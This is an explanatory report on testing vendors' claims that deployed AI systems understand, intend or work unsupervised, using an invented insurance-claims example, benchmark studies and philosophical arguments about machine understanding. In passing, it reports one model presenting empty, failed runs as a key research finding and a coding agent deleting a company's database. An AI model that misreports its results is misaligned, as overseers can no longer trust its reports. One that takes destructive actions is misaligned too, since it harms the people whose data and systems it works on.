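# What current AI systems can and cannot do: testing claims of understanding, intent and autonomy in deployed systems

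## The systems, the claims made about them and the terms needed to test them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces an output for people or other software to use, such as a risk score for a loan applicant, an answer to a question about a contract, or a payment from a bank account. Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies buy many of these systems from outside developers, who tend to describe them in terms ordinarily used for people, saying that a system understands a policy, decides a case or works by itself. How accurately these terms describe a given product is largely a factual question, which a buyer or an auditor can test. The right test depends on the kind of system and the claim.

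### Three kinds of system

A predictive model gives a new case a score or a class. Its developer collects past cases with recorded outcomes, such as insurance claims that investigators marked as proper or improper. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible, and the developer checks the result on past cases held back from training. The model's output is a number, such as 0.83, and nothing happens to the case until a person or a rule acts on it. Training fits the model to the recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. If investigators overlooked one type of fraud for years, the training data counts those claims as proper.

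A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Repeating this over a very large body of writing produces a network that can continue almost any passage. Developers then train it further to produce text that answers questions, reasons and follows instructions. They do this partly with example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the network produces many attempts and the training program adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as running code to see whether it works.

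An agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which takes several steps without a person dictating each one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary software that composes the model's input, reads the reply, carries out any tool call in it (such as a search or a change to a record) and includes the result in the next input. This loop runs until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the harness stops it. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together. In one example from the textbook, models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit reasoning and verification steps around them.

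An agent's output is an action, so a test has to check what changed. Zapier, which sells business automation, takes this approach in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Each task in this benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) gives the agent a request in a small simulated company, and the score depends only on the company's data after the agent finishes. An agent that reports a completed refund earns no credit if no refund went through. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on the human-resources tasks with a score of 43%.

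### Four claims about one product

In an invented example, a health insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. Product A is a predictive model that scores each claim's risk of being improper. Product B is an agent that reads a claim and pays or refuses it. The example is realistic enough, since KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes growing use of AI throughout the review of health claims. The seller of Product B promises that it handles claims, understands the policy terms, aims at a fair result and needs no supervision. These are four separate claims about the product, and evidence for one may do little to support the others.

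"Product B handles claims" is a statement about performance. The evidence for it is a success rate on a sample of the insurer's own claims, with the right answers settled beforehand by people who have not seen the system's output. That rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the recurring work of their own research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked it by the standards they apply to staff. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the rubric items on average. A seller could truthfully advertise that figure, even though Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task had an employee handed it in. Anyone making a performance claim should also state which kinds of task it covers, as the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) did when it judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial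 step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked.

For a buyer's purposes, a system understands a subject if it reaches answers by a process that tracks how the parts of the subject relate, so that its success carries over to new cases. A high success rate does not establish this, because the same correct answer can come from memorised test items or surface cues, as van Duijn and colleagues point out. Changed cases are better evidence. The insurer can take a claim that Product B paid and change only the date of treatment, moving it to the day after the cover lapsed. Product B should now refuse the claim. If the insurer only rewords the doctor's letter, the outcome should stay the same. Customer endorsements do not test understanding in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that launch testimonials for Anthropic's latest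 models mention how well the models understand the user's intent, but a satisfied user has mostly observed good results on their own tasks.

Intent is a harder term, and people disagree about whether it applies to software at all. International standards already use related words. For example, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes an ISO definition that treats decisions as one type of output, alongside content, forecasts and recommendations. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects that describing AI as "deciding" or "acting" implies much more: an intention of its own, an internal picture of the situation, a conscious choice and finally responsibility. It argues that AI systems have none of these, because people set their purposes from outside and any randomness is a design choice. The argument has some force on responsibility but is weaker on the internal picture, since van Duijn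 and colleagues review experiments that found representations of a situation inside language models. Knowing that people set a goal also does not tell us whether a particular action served it.

A narrower definition of intent, acting in order to bring about an outcome, avoids most of this dispute. The sign of such intent is that the system acts differently once the action no longer serves that outcome. Suppose that Product B refuses expensive claims more often than cheap ones. The insurer could rerun the same claims with the instruction changed so that a refusal saves no money. If the extra refusals vanish, that is some evidence that they served to save money. If they persist, the more likely explanation is that the product misreads complex claims. Even a clear result has limits. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that without a model of the agent's internal reasoning, one can only say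 that it "shows evidence of intending something".

A system's own account of its decisions is poor evidence either way. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) describes a system that, when asked what guided its decisions, produced the sentence "I weigh the risks and rewards of each outcome". Training on human writing makes such sentences likely whether or not any weighing took place. The same caution applies to the apology from a coding agent that deleted a company's data in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider literature, likewise concludes that claims of intentionality need independent support beyond the fact that intentional vocabulary fits.

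The promise that Product B needs no supervision is about autonomy, which is how much a system does before a person checks or approves it. For a deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, autonomy is easy to distinguish from intention. A standing order at a bank moves money every month without supervision but has no intentions, while a chess program may steer towards a win even though a person approves each move. Some philosophical writing nevertheless ties autonomy closely to intention, and *Active Inference* (2026) calls the two terms "somewhat interchangeable" when they describe an action.

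Whether Product B can safely run unsupervised depends on whether it treats the same claim the same way twice, whether it gives warning when it is likely to be wrong, and how bad its worst errors are. An average success rate doesn't capture these properties. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured such properties in 15 models released over 24 months and found only small improvements, although accuracy had risen a good deal. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Product announcements rarely distinguish between the two roles. When OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the model "can take on many time-consuming life tasks for you", and supported this with a benchmark of web use on which tasks were finished 1.9 times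 faster than before. Speed is a measure of performance and has little bearing on whether anyone should check the outcome before it takes effect.

### What the strongest systems do at the end of 2026

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. During the same year, engineers used agents to rewrite programs of several hundred thousand lines in days or months. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes a smaller job. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, and he knew of no public instructions for doing so. The model read the code of the two programs that control the device, worked out how to drive the lights and the knob, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

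AI systems are improving more slowly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, in fields like architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so the current figure is probably higher. But in November, Hong (2026) repeated Epoch's exercise with six models, including the two strongest on Epoch's capability index, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

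Some of the failures are odd for systems this capable. In the earlier Epoch test, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models under study. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced an accurate but joyless website with tests. Each flaw took minutes to repair once he pointed it out, but the model "did not notice any of these problems itself".

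Other failures cost money. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company used an agent to reconcile its ledger. When the agent reached a corrupted entry, the tool for handling it failed, and the agent kept retrying. It made more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software in under an hour and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved.

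Training appears to explain part of this unevenness. Epoch AI found an acceleration in AI capabilities on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and so give reinforcement learning a clear score. Work that calls for judgment offers no such score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

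Whether an insurance claim was improper often emerges only after an investigation, and sometimes never, so a system's record in mathematics is weak evidence of how well it will assess insurance claims. A buyer who assumes these systems do "only pattern matching" will expect failures that no longer occur, while one who assumes they think like experts will expect them to catch the kind of mistake that GPT-6 Astra reported as a discovery. Neither assumption is a safe basis for a purchase, so the insurer has to measure the product on its own insurance claims.

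### Counting the errors of Product A

In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a pilot in six states that uses AI in deciding whether to preapprove 13 medical services. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection. Such accounts show that the harm is real, but measuring how often a system errs also requires counting the cases it handled correctly.

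Product A gives each claim a score, and the insurer flags claims for human review if they score above a chosen cutoff. The figures here are invented. Of the 10,000 claims in a month, 200 are improper and 9,800 are sound. Product A flags 80% of the improper claims and 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
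| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from the table, each with a different denominator. The base rate is the share of all claims that are improper, which is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims that the system flags, which is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are improper, which is 160 out of 650, or about 25%.

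Readers of a sales brochure easily confuse the last two. A false-positive rate of 5% sounds as though 95% of flags were right, when in fact three flags in four fall on sound claims. The cause is the base rate. Sound claims outnumber improper ones by 49 to 1, so a small percentage of them is still a larger number than most of the improper ones. Writing *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of improper claims caught and *f* for the false-positive rate, the relation is:

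precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049) ≈ 0.25

If Product A kept the same *s* and *f* at another invented insurer, where 10% of claims were improper, its precision would be 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.045), or 64%, although the product would be unchanged. A precision figure from someone else's claims is therefore of little use to a buyer who does not know the base rate in those claims.

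Overall accuracy is misleading in a different way. Product A classifies 9,470 of the 10,000 claims correctly (94.7%). A rule that never flagged anything would score 98% while catching none of the improper claims.

The 40 missed claims are also much harder to find than the 490 wrong flags. Reviewers see every flagged claim and can sort the right flags from the wrong ones, but nobody reviewed the 9,350 claims that passed. About one in 234 of those is a miss, so a random check of 500 would find about two. To verify the 80% catch rate, an insurer has to pay for audits of many claims that look fine.

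The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. When Product A flags a sound claim, the claim goes to a reviewer who can release it, and the patient waits somewhat longer. If Product B made errors at the same rates, it would refuse 490 sound claims a month before anyone had read them.

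## What it would mean for an AI system to understand, and what a test of it must show

Many philosophers would find it too generous to say that a system understands a subject whenever the process behind its answers tracks how the parts of the subject relate to each other. They would say that a product could correctly handle every altered claim an insurer gave it and still understand nothing, because its words would mean nothing to it. No test could settle some versions of this objection, but others predict failures that a tester can look for.

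### Symbols and the things they stand for

The philosopher John Searle published his Chinese Room argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the reply the book prescribes and passes it back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only handles symbols by their form, so running the program doesn't give it understanding either.

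The usual reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work entirely in his head without learning what a single character meant. Defenders of the reply then say that the memorised rules form a second system in the same head, with abilities the man cannot report on. No experiment can settle this, since Searle grants from the start that the answers are perfect. For the same reason, the argument applies equally to a good product and a bad one, so it is of little use to the insurer choosing between them.

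The insurer does need to rule out a shortcut to good answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up each exchange in a gigantic database. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models do not work like that. The models memorise some training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that appears nowhere in the training data. A subtler worry is that they succeed on cases close to their training examples and fail on cases further away. Superficial changes to a task can make their performance collapse, which is evidence for this worry.

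In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a different problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would find only more characters in each definition, and never reach the things the words refer to. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

The strength of these replies depends on one's theory of meaning. According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to a thing through a chain of use that goes back to when people first gave the thing that name. A speaker can therefore refer to a thing while knowing little about it or having mostly false beliefs about it. If so, a model's words may inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text. Kripke also required the speaker to intend to use the name as others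 had, and philosophers disagree about whether a model can meet that condition or needs to. Another reply is that a word's meaning lies in its connections to other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although nobody can point to either, and text is full of evidence about such connections. Millière and Buckner's main doubt about this reply is whether statistical correlations amount to those connections or only resemble them.

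If the inherited-reference reply succeeds, the word "deductible" in Product B's output refers to the deductible, but so does the same word from a customer who has never understood what a deductible is. Because this theory allows reference without understanding, reference cannot support a claim of competence. The reply from connections is more useful to a buyer because it provides a test. A system that has the concept should also get right what follows from it, such as what a patient owes after meeting the deductible for the year.

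### What text alone can teach

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, although it has never seen the things the messages mention. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and what speakers use them to convey, which usually concerns things outside language. Training text contains only the words, so they argue that a system that learns from nothing else cannot learn the link.

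Unlike the Chinese Room, this story predicts that a system trained on text will fail when a request is new and the answer depends on how things in the world behave. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested how much meaning a model can recover from form alone. They replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in ordinary passages with random nonsense, keeping the word order, grammatical words and endings such as "-ing". They then asked language models to translate the result into English. Given a longer passage in this style, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original was "He dragged a second chair".

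Memory cannot explain all of this, because some of the texts were only hours or days old. One was a sports report about an American football player. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out from the pattern and the surviving numbers that he had made 88 receptions for 884 yards, and that his team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million. But it named the wrong teams and turned the player's years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". A passage about US federal law overriding state law came back with the right legal principle, but with cigarettes as the example instead of hearing aids.

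The results count against the idea that form carries almost no information about meaning. The relations among words roughly match the relations among things, and a model can use that match. A follower of Bender and Koller could still object that the models only got from words to other words. The keyboard that Mollick had Fable 5.2 turn into a game console is closer to the islander's emergency, since the request was new and the device either worked or didn't. Current models, unlike the octopus, have also had reinforcement learning on whether their attempts succeed. The prediction of failure has therefore held up poorly. But the mistakes in the translations should worry an insurer, because a claims department cannot use a fluent text that gets the gist right but reverses one detail.

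The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which described a language model as a system that stitches together words from its training data according to probabilities, without reference to their meaning. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later wrote that such models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, quotes that line and calls the parrot label an insult to the intelligence of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, who he says can surely tell competent language from mimicry. This argument is weak because fluent text easily misleads people. He argues more convincingly that using a language is what counts as knowing it. His five-year-old uses language very well but cannot diagram a sentence's grammar, so a model's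 failure to do so is little evidence that it doesn't know the language.

A system trained on strings of words may come to represent more than strings. People learn to speak from sounds, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Sceptics therefore cannot conclude that language models do not capture language from the argument that Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reconstruct and examine in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*. Its premises are that human language builds sentences from underlying structure, that language models are statistical and learn from strings of words, and that Noam Chomsky showed in 1957 that the surface statistics of strings cannot capture that structure. Millière and Buckner criticise a similar inference, that predicting text is all models do because developers train them to predict text.

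Whether a given network goes beyond the surface is an empirical question, and the answer varies. Futrell and Mahowald describe older networks that learned to turn statements into questions by a crude rule about word order. A later network, trained on the same data with a different objective, learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure. They conclude that it is hard to maintain that today's leading models do not understand language at all, but grant that the models' internal analyses of sentences can be wrong and do not always generalise as people's do. Their claim is about language in general, and even people who are fluent in a language can misread a particular document.

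### Whether a buyer can do without the concept

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that anyone who has to decide whether to trust an AI system's output cannot avoid the question of AI understanding. They set their view against three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" apply words like "understanding" to language models without reservation. "Deflationists" want to describe the models only in mathematical or statistical terms. "Indifferentists" think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann say people practise this last position more often than they defend it in print.

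Their argument begins with a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and gets an intriguing diagnosis. Like the deflationists, she describes everything the model does as pattern matching. But that description fits a brilliant diagnosis and an absurd one equally well, so she still has to work out which pattern matching to trust. The trustworthy kind responds to how a disease's causes, symptoms and treatments depend on one another, while the untrustworthy kind responds to which words often occur together. Although she uses neither word, she is distinguishing understanding from parroting.

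She can't rely on the model's track record alone, because a model can score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while making heavy use of shortcuts. Its record on similar patients would be better evidence, but which patients are similar depends on what disease this one has, which is what she is trying to find out. So she has to consider how the model reached its answer. She might ask whether the diagnosis would change if the cause did, or whether it fits the model's other answers about the course of the disease. Queloz and Beckmann point out that each question of this kind corresponds to some philosophical account of what understanding is.

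This argument works well against anyone who refuses to distinguish good pattern matching from bad, but it establishes less about the word "understanding". A deflationist can accept the distinction, call the good kind "reliable generalisation" and run the same tests. Queloz and Beckmann claim only that a recognisable descendant of the concept returns.

Their dismissal of track records also depends on the patient being unusual. Most claims at an insurer that handles 10,000 a month resemble earlier ones. If the mix of claims stays the same, the insurer can forecast next month's error rate from a random sample, without any theory of how the product works. The forecast doesn't cover claims that involve a rare clause, a rewritten policy or a treatment missing from the sample, so for those the insurer has the same problem as the doctor.

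Queloz and Beckmann argue against the anthropomorphisers that the ordinary concept of understanding supports inferences that fail for language models. A person who explains a rule well can usually apply it. A language model may explain a rule well but fail to apply it, because many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. Some researchers call this pattern Potemkin understanding. Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose a new definition, under which a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it has internal mechanisms that mirror the relevant structure of the subject, the case activates them correctly, and they control the answer.

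The definition separates the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its internal machinery is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that machinery governs the output. The distinction matters to a developer, because the repairs differ, but not to a patient whose claim was wrongly refused. Checking directly whether a model meets the definition would require looking inside it, which few insurers can do. When this isn't possible, Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing related abilities and trying new and altered cases, such as the claim with the changed treatment date. They regard the results as hints rather than conclusive evidence.

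### When a machine can check the answer

The doctor has to judge whether the model understands because she cannot check the diagnosis itself. Mathematicians were in a much better position in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check each step of an argument, instead of a conventional paper.

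The people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified within a day that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for this. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

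This procedure does not depend on what Claude understood. The same lines would prove the same theorem if a random process had happened to produce them. People did have to get the statement right, and that step can go wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) examines 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, many with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the conjecture.

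Whether people understand a model's output is a separate question from whether the model does. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge had made the proof harder to understand by lengthening it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted doing this for fun and guessed that most of the proof was unnecessary.

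De Toffoli and Duede make the philosophical objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Proofs have traditionally contained ideas that mathematicians could grasp, discuss and build on, and in principle anyone could check a proof without trusting someone else. They want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that still do this. Their objection concerns what mathematicians gain from the result, and it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. An insurance refusal letter can have the opposite problem, since the patient may understand it perfectly even though it is wrong.

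An insurer can use a checker for parts of a claim. Ordinary software can establish whether a treatment date fell within the period of cover or whether a bill exceeds a limit, so there is no reason to leave these questions to a language model. But no program can certify that a hospital stay was medically necessary, and experienced assessors may disagree about it. Queloz and Beckmann's doctor faces the same difficulty, as does their judge, who must weigh a sentence recommended by a model. In these fields, instead of using a checker, evaluators usually test a system on sample cases whose answers people have settled, then infer how it will perform on other cases.

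### From a claim to a test

That inference is only as good as the match between the test and the ability in question. Psychologists, who have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, call this match construct validity. The Lean code for Lech's conjecture had a similar mismatch, because the check was sound but checked the wrong thing.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmarks for language models do in this respect. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an automatic screen followed by expert reading left 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine specialists then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. Almost all the papers had at least one weakness. The review ends with eight recommendations,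 which can be grouped into four steps that a buyer can also follow.

| Step | Recommendations of Bean and colleagues | What they found in the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Define it precisely and measure its parts separately | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Choose tasks that need it | Keep other abilities out of the result; sample representatively; state the limits of reused material; guard against test items in training data | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
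| Choose a score | Report statistical uncertainty; analyse the errors | 81.3% scored at least partly by exact match; 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Limit the conclusion | Justify the claim that the test measures the ability | 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity |

The exact percentages are uncertain. Two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample also leaves out everything since 2024 and the benchmarks that companies publish outside these conferences. But buyers continue to encounter many benchmarks built this way, and an error of a few points would still leave about five papers in six reporting no statistical uncertainty.

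Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Its makers defined what they were testing and wrote new problems for it. However, the problems require reading comprehension and calculation as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer may come from a failure in any of the three. Models also did markedly worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are less comfortable when people cite it as evidence of logical reasoning.

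### "Product B understands our policy terms"

The insurer can now put the seller's claim through the same four steps. All the figures that follow are invented.

The test begins with a written definition of understanding. Product B understands the policy if, given a claim file and the current policy, it reaches the outcome the policy requires, including for combinations of terms that are new to it. This covers applying a single clause, combining two clauses, and recognising an exception to an exclusion. For example, the policy excludes cosmetic surgery except where it repairs damage from an accident. The definition does not cover detecting forged invoices. It also leaves out reciting a clause, because a product can do that without being able to apply the clause.

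A random sample of the month's claims can be used to estimate overall performance, but it is a poor test of whether a product applies policy terms, since a product that paid every claim would score 98%. The insurer therefore assembles 300 claims in which a term decides the outcome, half of them payable and half not, in each of the three groups. Some come from past files, and claims staff write others around newly drafted clauses that cannot be in any training data. Two senior assessors independently decide the correct answer for each claim, and the insurer excludes any on which they disagree. It also asks Product B to extract the diagnosis and the dates from each file, so that it can tell a failure to read a scanned letter from a failure to apply the policy.

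The insurer scores Product B by the number of correct outcomes. It records separately whether the product cites the right clause, because a correct citation does not show that the clause determined the outcome.

| What decides the claim | Claims | Correct outcomes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single clause | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Two clauses together | 90 | 84 | 93% |
| An exception to an exclusion | 60 | 39 | 65% |
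| Total | 300 | 270 | 90% |

A seller would quote the 90% for all claims. For a share *p* measured on *n* claims, an approximate 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 87% to 93% for all claims and 53% to 77% for the exceptions, where tossing a coin would score 50%. In 18 of the 21 errors on the exceptions, Product B refused a claim it should have accepted under the exception. A plausible explanation is that any mention of cosmetic surgery leads to a refusal, whatever the rest of the file contains.

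The insurer can say that this version of Product B, working with the current policy, reached the right outcome in 147 of 150 claims that depended on a single clause. Saying that Product B understands the policy terms would not be justified, because its results on exceptions to exclusions suggest that it does not. The insurer also should not treat 90% as a forecast of monthly accuracy, because it deliberately filled the test with claims that are harder than its usual mix.

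## Testing understanding by changing the questions

A student who does well in a good exam can usually handle questions it didn't include. People tend to misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, and examiners know which questions reveal those misunderstandings. A language model may go wrong in ways that no examiner has thought of. In 2023, after OpenAI's GPT-4 scored highly on exams that US lawyers and doctors take, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such exams measure abilities that people carry over into practice, but "tell us almost nothing" about a model.

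### Why an exam can be valid for people only

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, made this argument precise. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each example *x* the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Write *c* for the correct interpretation and *H* for the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions for which the following is true:

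if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will repeat the mistake from one haiku to the next, so a question or two will expose it. But the condition covers only the interpretations in *H*. A model whose interpretation lies outside *H* can answer every keystone question correctly and still get other uses of the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the façades that supposedly passed for real villages.

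Like the insurer's random sample of claims, an exam still predicts how a model will do on more questions from the same source. Predicting how it will do on a different task, such as settling claims, requires separate evidence.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues chose definitions as their keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether an example fitted the concept, to write an example under set constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme and, when asked, said that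 they did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. Because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgments right, they doubled the error rate for judging so that guessing would score 1. The 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the judgments were wrong. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, and halves all three to undo it. It should have halved only the judging figure, because the other two were not doubled.

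The post's better objection is that students often recite definitions they cannot apply, and the study had no human comparison group. If many people would also define a concept and then misuse it, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the result doesn't distinguish models from people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by trying a stricter keystone that required several correct judgments as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. The post's author also doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

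All seven models are now old, and even at the time, self-contradiction was becoming less common. When the researchers asked models to write an example and then classify it in a separate query, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, but o3-mini, an early reasoning model, in under 2%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this check to ten models, most of them newer, and 491 concepts. GPT-5.2 usually recognised its own valid examples, with an agreement of 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answer the new question, its agreement was 0.13, which is hard to tell from chance on so small a sample.

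Self-agreement was a poor guide to safety. On a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, models with higher self-agreement repeated more of the mistakes. This pattern appeared in comparisons between models, but it did not predict which concepts a given model would get wrong. It is still a concern for deployers whose products review their own refusals, because a consistent product may approve the same error twice.

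*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of the original study on newer models. It used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. Five models then had to use each rule in five further ways: writing it as a program, telling valid pairs from invalid ones, making a new pair, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles. Each model passed all five further tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, 25 to 52 points below its ordinary score. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the range was 1% to 8%.

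These drops overstate the gap between knowing a rule and using it, because even a solver that makes only occasional slips is less likely to pass five tests than one. Beger and colleagues examined this on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while one test repeated five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Most of the failures in this comparison would therefore have appeared even if the task had not changed. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) similarly found that openly available models often inferred a rule but failed to apply it consistently to ten test grids. Beger and colleagues also ran their models mostly at low reasoning effort and did not formally measure how people do on the new puzzles.

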